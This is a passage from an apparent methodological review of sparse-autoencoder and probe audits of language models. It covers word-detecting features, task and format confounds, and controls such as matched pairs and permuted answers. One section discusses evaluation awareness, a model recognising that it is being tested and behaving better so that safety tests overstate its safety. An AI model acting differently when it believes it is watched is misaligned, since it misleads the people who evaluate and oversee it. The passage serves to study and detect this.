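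Changing one object changes the failure rate by more than 80 percentage points, so the word itself has a real effect, but a simple count of failures by object would have found this without an SAE. After the "keys" prompts were removed, only 5 features remained significant, and the largest *d* was about 1.40. Part of this drop comes from having only 19 failures left, which makes any difference harder to detect. One feature that lost significance had been more active on successes and had a more promising label, about giving and offering, which happen in every prompt.

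### Testing features for reasoning

In that audit, the word occupied a single slot in a template. Words are harder to separate from behaviour when the behaviour has its own typical phrases. For example, models that reason step by step often write "wait", "let me" or "first, I need to". Many researchers look for "reasoning features" by contrastive selection, which means picking the features whose strengths differ most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. A feature that only detects "wait" would rank highly in such a comparison.

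Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what features selected in this way respond to. They compared each of two collections of written-out reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, with ordinary text. They cut all passages to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest strength in each passage, and kept the 100 features with the largest *d*. They ran this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combined three models with several layers and both collections, and the other eight used different models or ranking statistics.

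For each candidate, they found the words in the reasoning text that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting three at the start or scattering them through the passage, and used the result from the most effective one. The insertion significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidates in the main configurations and 43–96% in the other eight configurations.

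These figures include effects as small as *d* = 0.2. If only effects of at least 0.8 count, the range falls to 23–66% in the main configurations and is 1–8% in the two older Gemma 2 models. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, with the mathematics problems, insertion raised the average strength from 416 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The comparison passages had nothing inserted, so part of the increase may come from inserting words of any kind. Inserting unrelated words into a second set of passages would have measured that part.

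Some candidate features barely responded to inserted words. For these, Ma and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what the feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature to at least half its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that should keep the reasoning but bring the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts at each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind.

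None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the other eight configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B activated on the word "I" in "First, I need to", including in a passage about coring an apple. Another responded to first-person plans full of adverbs such as "effectively". It did not activate when Gemini restated a subtraction problem about stickers in plain sentences, although the arithmetic was the same.

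Some counterexamples separate the wording from the reasoning less clearly. A passage about assembling a bookshelf counts as free of reasoning, even though its narrator looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. For another feature, the strongly activating passages contain planning about how to answer a question, but one supposed paraphrase only states a fact about how AI systems use context, so it removes the planning as well as the original words.

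The criteria are also strict. If a real reasoning feature activates on 90% of suitable texts and its misses are independent, it will miss at least three of 50 paraphrases about 90% of the time. But this strictness can't explain most of the results. Where Ma and colleagues report the length of the search, three-quarters of the features took at most two rounds, and the hypothetical reasoning feature would miss at least three of the ten paraphrases in two rounds only about 7% of the time.

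They also amplified three top features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, by twice the feature's maximum strength. Accuracy was 26.7% on a mathematics competition before amplification and 10.0% to 26.7% after. On difficult science questions, it was 37.9% before and 13.6% to 33.3% after. Changes this large can damage a model's writing in general, so the lower scores don't show what the features represent. The researchers also did not ablate the features. Their evidence therefore mostly shows what activates these features and leaves open whether the model uses them.

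### Why the penalty favours a recurring word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the word and lose the reasoning, even if the activation contains both. They write an activation on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector **g** represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over *n* further directions. Once **g** is scaled by *b*, its typical strength in any one of these directions is *b*/√*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

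As in the bank example, the penalty sets every strength below λ/2 to zero and reduces the others by λ/2. The cue survives because all its strength lies in one direction. The reasoning signal may be just as strong in total, but most of it disappears once the strength in each direction is below the threshold. Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives an upper limit on the share of the signal's squared strength that the SAE recovers, on average:

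$$\text{recovered share}\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

The quantity *u* is the threshold divided by the typical strength in one direction. With λ/*b* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25*b*, and the results are:

| Directions (*n*) | Typical strength in each | Upper limit on recovered share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25*b* | 48% | 15% |
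| 64 | 0.125*b* | 5% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 0.0625*b* | under 0.01% | 0.0006% |

The last column comes from an exact formula in the paper's proof. A cue with the same total strength, *a* = *b*, would keep three-quarters of its strength, or 56% of its squared strength, in every row.

Ma and colleagues use this idealised calculation to motivate their experiments. It assumes that the SAE already has exactly the right directions, all at right angles to each other, and that it finds the best possible strength for each. It leaves out how training arrives at those directions.

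The theorem's most important assumption is that no single direction represents reasoning. If the model marked every change of plan with one strong direction, the SAE would keep that direction for the same mathematical reason it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss a signal spread across many directions, but experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning is such a signal.

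The argument is also weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number *K* of features on each token. The paper's limit for these is (*K*/*n*)(2 ln 2*n* + 2), which exceeds 100% when *K* = 64 and *n* = 256, so it rules nothing out. The 64 strongest directions would then hold about 72% of the signal's squared strength. But a different 64 would be active on each passage, so an auditor looking for one feature that follows reasoning would still not find it.

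### When the word is part of the behaviour

Ma and colleagues caution against treating words and reasoning as opposites. Reasoning in text always involves language, and a recurring word can be part of how a model reasons. When a model writes "wait", for example, the word may help cause the change of plan that follows. Their results also don't rule out features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent together.

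*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed features that were especially active while a model wrote out its reasoning. The model then used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the required box. The paper concludes that the same features carry both the reasoning and the structure of formal output. The suppression might instead have damaged the model's writing in general, but in either case an auditor could not describe these features as being only about reasoning.

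Part of the difficulty may come from reading one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two SAEs trained on single tokens. They had a language model write passages containing five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). The model also rewrote each passage twice, once keeping the reasoning without the usual words and once keeping the words without the reasoning. They chose one backtracking feature from each SAE before testing it on these rewrites.

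The features from the single-token SAEs detected under 5% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the feature from an SAE trained to rebuild the chunk average detected 66%. In a separate blind rating of 1,000 random features from each SAE, 34.8% of the chunk SAE's features represented a concept beyond surface form, compared with 17.2% for one of the single-token SAEs.

The rewrites were a harder test for the single-token SAEs, because they removed the words that had activated those SAEs' features and kept such words in the passages without reasoning. They contained nothing similar to mislead the chunk features. Still, the 66% indicates that the model's activations hold information about backtracking that remains when the wording changes. The model may therefore represent more than the word "wait" even when a single-token feature detects only that word.

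*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports a related weakness in single-token features, which predicted most properties of a reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistical baselines did. For an audit, however, an average over a longer chunk doesn't show at which token something happened, and it dilutes a signal that appears only at the moment of decision.

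### A success that needed only words

Word detectors can also make an SAE look more capable than it is. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In this method, a person ablates features to remove a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant property. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier was right only 63% of the time on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, because it had partly learned to detect gender.

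The researchers identified 67 features that strongly influenced the classifier, read what activated them, and judged 55 to be unrelated to the profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on the balanced set to 88.5%. Some retraining raised it to 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

Biographies signal gender mostly through words such as "he", "she" and "Mr", so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that SAE features separate one concept from another inside a model. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its context. Ablating only these ten gives 85.6%, while ablating the other 45 gives 84%. On whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession does worst, the figures are 72.3% for the ten and 58.5% for the other 45.

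The same result is possible without an SAE. When pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the biased training biographies, a classifier trained on the model's first layer scores 93.7% on the balanced set. A classifier trained on the fourth layer, which the original experiment used, scores 86.5%.

The experiment also became a way of grading SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and scored the result as

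$$S=\frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after ablation, the biased classifier, and a classifier trained directly on the wanted property. With the figures above, ablating all 55 features scores (88.5 − 63)/(93 − 63) = 0.85, and ablating the ten from the embedding layer scores 0.75. Most of the available credit therefore goes to features that can only detect tokens. Karvonen and colleagues added a second dataset of product reviews, in which the two properties are the product category and the rating. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes both datasets.

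The classifier tested with SHIFT did use gendered words, and ablating the features for those words changed its decisions, so in this case features that detect words also drove decisions. But this result is little evidence that SHIFT would also work when no particular words mark the difference, such as when separating correct answers from answers that merely please the user.

### Applying the checks in an audit

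Suppose that, in the bank example, a feature labelled "financial distress" is stronger on refused applications than on approved ones. The auditor can start by listing the words in the applications on which the feature is strongest, since its label may be based on quite different text. If "overdraft" heads the list, the auditor can then split the applications by whether they contain the word and recompute the AUC in each group. If the AUC falls to about 0.5 in both groups, this suggests that the feature's association with refusals came from the word. If one group has only a handful of refusals, as in the "keys" audit, the auditor needs to generate more cases before drawing that conclusion.

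The second check is to insert the word where it should make no difference, for example in a sentence saying that the applicant has never had an overdraft. A second copy of each application should have an unrelated sentence of the same length instead. The auditor should record both the feature's strength and the model's decision. If the word activates the feature but the decision stays the same, the feature detects the word, and the model does not base its decision on the word alone. If the decision also changes, the model reacts to the word "overdraft" even when the applicant has never had one, whether or not the feature contributes to the decision.

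The third check is to paraphrase the text, keeping the applicant's finances the same and removing the words on the list. A feature for financial distress should stay active. If it doesn't, it may detect only the words, or it may be one of the many features that activate unreliably even on text that suits them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2, 1,347 of the tested features had accurate labels. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

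Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples, so the new texts were not at fault. An auditor should therefore also write new applications that keep the suspect words and see how often the feature fails to activate on them. Only a clearly higher failure rate on the paraphrases than on these applications suggests that the feature depends on the words.

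A paraphrase also changes more than one feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ablating a feature with rewriting the text to remove it, and measures how much each rewrite changes the target feature and all the other active features. Without measuring the other features, an auditor cannot tell whether the target feature contributed to a change in the decision after a paraphrase.

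The last check is to repeat the analysis on new applications, once with the original feature fixed in advance and once with all features ranked again. The fixed feature will often look somewhat weaker, because the auditor chose it for having the largest effect in the first sample. If other features now rank highest, the auditor should check which words activate them and group those that respond to the same word. Ablating each group together avoids the weakness of the single-feature ablation in the "keys" audit. The five runs of that audit varied only the prompts, so repeating the analysis with a second SAE would also test whether the finding depends on the SAE used.

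## Separating the decision from the task, format and answer order

Paraphrasing a prompt shows whether a feature depends on particular words. But a feature can stay active under every paraphrase because it responds to something broader, such as the kind of request, the layout of the prompt or the order of the answer options. If the model's decisions also vary with that property, the feature will appear to predict them.

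### How a task feature comes to predict refusals

In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 loan applications and 100 recipe requests. It declines 70 of the applications and 10 of the recipe requests. A feature labelled "loan application" is equally strong on every application and off on every recipe request. The label is accurate, and no rewording of an application turns the feature off.

The AUC compares each of the 80 refusals with each of the 120 other replies, which makes 9,600 pairs:

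| Refused prompt | Accepted prompt | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Recipe | 70 × 90 = 6,300 | 1 |
| Recipe | Loan | 10 × 30 = 300 | 0 |
| Loan | Loan | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | ½ (tie) |
| Recipe | Recipe | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ (tie) |

The credit adds up to 7,800 out of 9,600, which gives an AUC of 0.81. Cohen's *d* is about 1.6, twice the usual threshold for a large effect. But among the loans alone, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50, so the feature does not separate refused applications from approved ones.

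A task feature can also outrank a better candidate. Suppose a second feature is active on 42 of the 70 refused loans and on nothing else. Its AUC is 0.80 among the loans but 0.76 over all 200 prompts, so an auditor who ranks features on all the prompts will put "loan application" above it.

The pooled AUC is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\mathrm{pooled}} = w\,A_{\mathrm{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

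Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both prompts come from the same task. In the example, *w* is 0.31, *A*<sub>within</sub> is 0.50 and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.95. With *T* tasks of equal size and equal refusal rates, *w* is 1/*T*. Auditors usually want a large and varied set of prompts, but the more tasks it contains, the more the pooled figure depends on comparing prompts from different tasks.

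Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They used collections of runs in which the same AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, had tried the same task several times. Over 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compared different combinations of model and task. As a control, they scored each run by how often that model failed at that task, without looking at the run. On 80,036 coding runs, this score had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-task AUC of exactly 0.500.

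They also trained probes to predict failure during the first ten turns of a run, using activations from two open models that had made ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. The average within-task AUC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, although the activations identified which software project a task came from with an AUC of up to 1.00. For the second model, the data could rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal. These probes were not SAE features and did not predict a choice, but within-task AUC is calculated the same way for any score.

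*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar gap with a measure of how certain a model is of each token it writes. The measure separated correct from incorrect answers with a pooled AUC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that many studies could not detect such a gap because they used one attempt per problem, which leaves no same-problem pairs and makes *w* zero.

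Repeating a prompt does not always solve this. The activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything, is the same on every attempt. A feature read there therefore has an AUC of 0.50 across repeated answers to one prompt, even if it determines how likely the model is to refuse. For a decision the model makes in a single reply, the auditor has to compare different applications of the same kind.

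### Readouts that mostly describe the task

Task features are prominent in readouts partly because an obvious way to sort a readout is by strength, which tends to put whatever all the prompts have in common near the top. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to explain the choices of simulated people in economic experiments. The model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with a 65,536-feature SAE at layer 50 of 80. In one experiment, 40 simulated agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens (the experiment's currency) and a 50% chance of a larger or smaller prize.

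With no further instructions, the agents switched to the gamble once the prize reached about 125 tokens. When the prompt gave them a risk-taking personality, they switched at about 20. Yet the same two features ranked first and second for every agent in both conditions. One was labeled as relating to decisions involving probabilities and comparisons of numbers, and the other to having to choose from a given set of options.

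Fan and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the agents use probabilities to make rational choices. But both labels describe the task, and the ranking stayed the same while the agents' behaviour changed a great deal, so the ranking can't explain why one agent gambles and another does not. These features may still affect the choice, since their strengths could have changed even though their ranks did not.

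In a second experiment, agents accepted or rejected a share of 100 tokens that another player offered them. An altruistic personality lowered the smallest offer they accepted from about 30 tokens to 10. The top three features, which concerned payoffs, game theory and the language of offers, again stayed much the same.

The lottery would allow a better comparison, because prizes of 120 and 130 tokens give almost identical prompts but fall on either side of the point where the agents normally switch. Between the two, a feature for prize size should rise slightly, while a decision variable should change sharply. With the risk-taking personality, the sharp change should move with the agents' choices to around 20 tokens, while the feature for prize size should behave as before.

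Looking beyond the strongest features also matters. When Fan and colleagues amplified two risk-related features, the agents switched to the gamble at about 50 tokens. One of these features then ranked first, though it had not been among the strongest before. This doesn't establish that the model normally relies on it, but an auditor who read only the top of the original list would have missed it.

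Restricting the analysis to one task removes only part of the problem, because prompts within a task also fall into groups. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied eleven simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They fitted linear probes to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from the activation's score along one feature's direction. Within each task, they grouped prompts by correct answer and number of tokens.

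If *s* is the score and *y* the log-probability, the coefficient of a probe fitted to a whole task splits into two parts:

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{\text{within groups}}(s,y)+\mathrm{cov}_{\text{between groups}}(s,y)}{\mathrm{var}(s)}$$

For the selected features, the between-group part made up a median of 63% of the coefficient in GPT-2, 82% in the two Gemma 2 models and 66% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of a typical coefficient therefore came from contrasts between different answers and prompt lengths, even though the task was the same.

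An auditor of loan decisions can use this method but needs different groups. Guo and colleagues wanted to explain how probable a given answer was, so they could hold the answer fixed. In the loan audit, the answer is the decision itself, so grouping by it would leave no difference within each group to explain. Each group should instead contain applications of the same length and type, including both approvals and refusals.

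### Does an "evaluation" feature detect the layout?

Format is a particular problem when researchers look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will overstate how safe it is. Researchers have trained probes to detect this recognition by separating test questions from ordinary chat messages. But test questions, unlike chat messages, usually have a fixed layout, often with lettered options.

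Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties by crossing them. She used standard benchmark questions and real chat messages, and had a language model rewrite some of the chat messages as benchmark questions. For tests without the usual layout, she took the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. She trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, on benchmark questions against chat messages, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24:

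| Prompts | True context | Layout | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Openings from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications match the layout almost perfectly. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages, so length does not explain the result. Formality doesn't either, because the probe classified almost none of the chat messages as "evaluation" even after they were rewritten in an academic tone but kept free-form.

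The second probe looks much better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the context, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. A probe that had learned to recognise dialogue openings and machine-rewritten chat messages would get the same scores. Testing it on a fifth source, such as a different conversational benchmark, would help to distinguish these explanations.

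This evidence is about probes on one model, but one problem carries over to SAE features. An auditor who picks the features that differ most between benchmark questions and chat messages makes the same comparison as the standard probe, with the same confound. Unlike a probe, a finished feature can't be retrained on all four kinds of prompt, but the auditor can keep only features that differ between evaluation and deployment in both layouts.

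Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, provide a small, exploratory example. They measured SAE features of Gemma 3 1B on Devbunova's prompts. Feature 547 had the largest excess on evaluation prompts, with an average strength of 23.1 against 15.9 on deployment prompts. Feature 15,800 also ranked near the top and was the only one with an interpretable label, related to the word "statement". Their average strengths on each kind of prompt are:

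| Prompts | Context | Feature 547 | Feature 15,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Openings from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Chat messages | Deployment | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Chat messages in a formal tone | Deployment | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Chat messages rewritten as questions | Deployment | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, in a formal tone | Deployment | 1.0 | 1.5 |

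Feature 547 is weak on every prompt with a benchmark layout and much stronger on free-form prompts, whatever the context. How much stronger it is on evaluation prompts overall therefore depends on how many prompts of each layout the comparison includes. Feature 15,800 is strong only on the original benchmark questions, so it may reflect how those questions are written. Neither feature is stronger on evaluation prompts in both layouts.

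The model may still represent the context in some other way. In ten Gemma models, Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on separate contrasting prompts and tested them on the crossed prompts. The probe at each model's best layer had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.75. That is above chance, but picking the best of 25 or more layers inflates the figure. The average AUC over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60.

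Another test of evaluation awareness uses synthetic multiple-choice questions as evaluation prompts and real user requests as deployment prompts. A probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of them. The researchers conclude that the model's representation does not depend on format. But several of the rewrites add the same instructions to every prompt, which leaves the original difference between the two classes intact.

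Crossing one pair of layouts may not be enough either. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six of presenting it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. For each pair, he took the difference between the average activations as the "evaluation" direction. Across ten models, directions from the same wordings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 for directions from different wordings.

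New wordings can't rotate an SAE's features, whose directions are already fixed, but they can change which feature ranks first. Collecting more tasks with the same wording will hardly help. Noël calculated a reliability coefficient, from 0 to 1, for using such scores to compare models. It was 0.018 with one pair of wordings, and would rise to 0.021 with unlimited tasks or 0.541 with unlimited wordings. An auditor should therefore repeat the selection with several wordings and see which features recur.

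### A screened audit of wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions allow stricter tests, because an auditor can change the layout and the answer order without changing the question. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used such questions to look for features that cause wrong answers. They drew the questions from eight datasets covering common sense, science, medicine, academic subjects, popular misconceptions and fact-checking. They tested the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features at two layers of each model.

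Each question appeared in three prompt templates and up to four answer orders. The models gave only a letter, reasoned before giving a letter, or gave a letter and then reasoned. These variations produced almost 1.5 million prompts. Classifiers built on the SAE features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUC of 0.715.

To find out how much of this came from the form of the question, the researchers gave every feature four artifact scores:

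| Score | Prompts compared | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Same question and template, different answer orders | The feature's strength depends on which letter is correct |
| Template | Same question and answer order, different templates | Its strength depends on the template |
| Order | Same question and template, different answer orders | Reordering the answers accounts for much of the variance in its strength |
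| Text | All questions | Its strength follows text length, question category, vocabulary or similarity between answers |

They converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, meaning the same dataset, model, SAE, response mode and token position. A letter score of 0.90 means that the feature depends on the correct letter more than 90% of those features do. The overall artifact risk is the highest of the four:

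$$a_f=\max\{q_f^{\text{letter}},\,q_f^{\text{template}},\,q_f^{\text{order}},\,q_f^{\text{text}}\}$$

A feature failed the screen if its risk was above 0.80 in any setting that contributed evidence for it. The risk is a relative rank, not the probability that the feature is an artifact.

The researchers adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements, to these models and applied the same scores to the features it chose. The method predicted errors well (AUC 0.775), but 679 of its 711 features (95.5%) scored above the 0.80 cut-off in every setting where it selected them. Only nine scored below the cut-off in every such setting.

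Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether features that passed their screen affected the answers. They chose 55 that predicted errors and whose directions mostly favoured either the correct letter or the strongest wrong one. They changed one feature at a time, setting its strength to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They made these changes at the last token of the prompt, throughout the question or throughout the answer options.

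The main measure was the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong letter. For comparison, the researchers made the same changes to random active features and, at the last token only, to HalluSAE features:

| Where and which features | Interventions | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, screened | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
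| Question, random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Options, screened | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Options, random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Last token, screened | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Last token, random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| Last token, HalluSAE | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

In the question and the options, the screened features moved the margin more than random ones and corrected a larger share of the wrong answers, 0.19% against 0.06%. But they corrected 35 answers and turned 36 correct ones wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt combinations, because each combination went through five interventions. At the last token, the screened features had less effect than random ones.

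The advantage also shrank once the researchers adjusted for the size of each change and other differences between the interventions, and it remained clear only in the answer options. Raising a feature across the three levels steadily increased the size of the margin change in only about 52% of cases. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the template or the answer order changed, and screened features were not clearly more likely than random ones to keep pushing the margin the same way.

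A real mechanism for errors should still work when an answer moves from option B to option D. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their features reflect competition between answers in a particular context. They tested only two small models and four layers, and changed one feature at a time, so their results don't rule out a mechanism spread over many features.

### What each control costs

No single control removes all of these confounds, and each has its own cost:

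| Control | What it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring within each task | Differences between tasks | Tasks with only one outcome drop out |
| Matched pairs | Everything except the property that differs within the pair | The auditor has to think of the property in advance |
| Crossed design | Overlap between context and format | It needs unusual prompts, and their number multiplies |
| Permuted answers | Effects of answer letters and positions | Every question has to run several times |
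| Held-out tasks | Features that work on only one task | It may reject a variable the model uses on only one task |

Scoring within each task is usually the easiest to add, because it needs no new prompts if the existing ones include both outcomes. But in the loan example it uses only 3,000 of the 9,600 pairs, and the loss can be worse in real data. Of the 500 software tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, only 203 had both successes and failures for one of the models, and a limit on run length left 142 for that model's probes. If a model refuses every application of one kind, there are no differing decisions to compare within that kind.

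How broadly a task is defined also matters. If "loans" includes both mortgages and car loans, a feature that detects mortgages can still be mistaken for one that tracks the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to interrupt a conversation. Many examples of silence came from ordinary dialogue, while the interruptions came from reconstructed scenarios. Within families of similar scenarios, probes applied before the model reasoned did little better than a text-only baseline. Probes applied after the reasoning were almost perfect, but by then the model may already have written out its decision.

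Matched pairs give the most controlled comparison. The auditor could copy each application, change only the postcode, and record both the feature and the decision. If the decision changes in 5 pairs out of 100, those 5 show whether the feature changes with it. A feature that changes just as much in the other 95 follows the postcode and not the decision. This method tests only the properties the auditor chose to vary, so it works better as a check on candidate features already found with the SAE.

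Crossed designs take more work, because each added property multiplies the number of combinations, and some combinations barely exist in natural text. Devbunova had to use dialogue openings as a stand-in for informal tests, which is the main reason her second probe is hard to interpret. Permuting answers avoids this problem, since every version is a normal question with the same meaning, but it works only when the options can appear in any order. Reordering can also change the model's decision, so the auditor has to record the decision for every order.

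Testing on held-out tasks does not fully separate the decision from the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor that saw only a task's description and the name of its software project, then tested it on new tasks. Its pooled AUC was about 0.60 on two collections, but its within-task AUC was 0.50, which is chance level. It had learned which kinds of task tend to be difficult, and this carried over to the new tasks. A feature for financial requests could carry over from loans to insurance claims in the same way, so the auditor should also score each held-out task separately.

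### When a screen removes a feature the model uses

A strict screen can also discard the features an auditor is looking for. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use percentile scores, so about a fifth of features exceed 0.80 on each score, however small the artifacts are. If the four scores were independent, 59% of features (1 − 0.8⁴) would exceed 0.80 on at least one and fail in a single setting. The scores are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but a feature also has to pass in every setting that contributed evidence for it. Of 81,304 candidates at positions that did not require knowing the right answer, 2,205 survived the screen and several other filters.

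This arithmetic can't explain the result for HalluSAE. With four scores, at most 80% of the tested features can fail in any one setting, but HalluSAE's features failed in 98.9% of the cases where the method selected them. They are therefore more closely tied to letters, templates, answer order or text than most features are. But they also had far more influence on the model's preferences, moving the margin by 1.760 on average, compared with 0.154 for the screened features at the same token. A change of 1.760 multiplies or divides the odds between the two leading answers by about 5.8, while a change of 0.154 does so by about 1.2.

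The comparison is not entirely fair, because the HalluSAE features were active on a median of 58% of prompts and the screened ones on about 0.13%. The screen may favour rare features, because a feature active on 0.13% of prompts can have a correlation of at most about 0.04 with a property that half of the prompts share, so it is unlikely to get a high text score for a common property. The large margin changes led to few corrections, so they are not evidence that HalluSAE had found the cause of the errors.

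A more basic difficulty with the letter score is that a feature can score high on it and still directly control the reply. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to turn its preferred answer into a letter. Suppose a feature at the last token represents "the answer is B" and makes the model write "B". In a model that usually answers correctly, this feature will be active mainly when B is the correct letter and will turn off when the answers are reordered, so it will get high letter and order scores. The feature doesn't explain why the model preferred the content of that answer, but it may be the most important feature in the dictionary if the auditor wants to know whether the model favours the letter B whatever it stands for.

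The same applies to properties of the input. A text score would count against a postcode feature in the bank's model because the feature's strength follows the wording of the application. In a discrimination audit, that would remove the feature the auditor is trying to find.

Scoring within tasks can also miss features that affect decisions. The "loan application" feature might help explain why the model refuses loans more often than recipes, even though it does not explain why the model refused one applicant and approved another. A model could apply a stricter standard whenever it detects a financial request, and a feature that triggers this standard would have an AUC of 0.50 within every task.

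Using artifact scores to sort features is safer than using them to decide which features to delete. The auditor can label each feature with the confound it follows, then run the same intervention on features that passed and features that failed. Comparing features that are active about equally often would remove the imbalance in the HalluSAE comparison. If a feature with a high letter score changes the reply, the auditor can find out what it controls by reordering the options and repeating the intervention. The feature will keep pushing the model towards the same letter if it represents that letter, or towards the answer's new position if it represents the answer's content.

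## Comparing the features with simpler readouts

A feature can pass every check for words, tasks and layouts and still add nothing to what a simpler method would find. In the "keys" audit, a simple count or a classifier on raw activations would have done just as well. Training an SAE and labelling its features takes far more work than either, so auditors who rely on one have to show what they gained from the extra work.

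An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information about a prompt that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. What an SAE can add is a description, because a feature comes with a label while a probe is only a list of weights. Four simpler readouts help to show whether it adds anything:

| Simpler readout | What it means if it does as well as the features |
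|---|---|
| Word counts or a text search | The text alone reveals the pattern, so the auditor did not need the activations |
| A probe on raw activations | The SAE does not make the information easier to detect |
| Single neurons | The model's own units would have served, with no dictionary to train |
| Random directions | Any large enough collection of directions would contain a good match |

Even an SAE that beat all four would not have shown that the model uses what its features detect.

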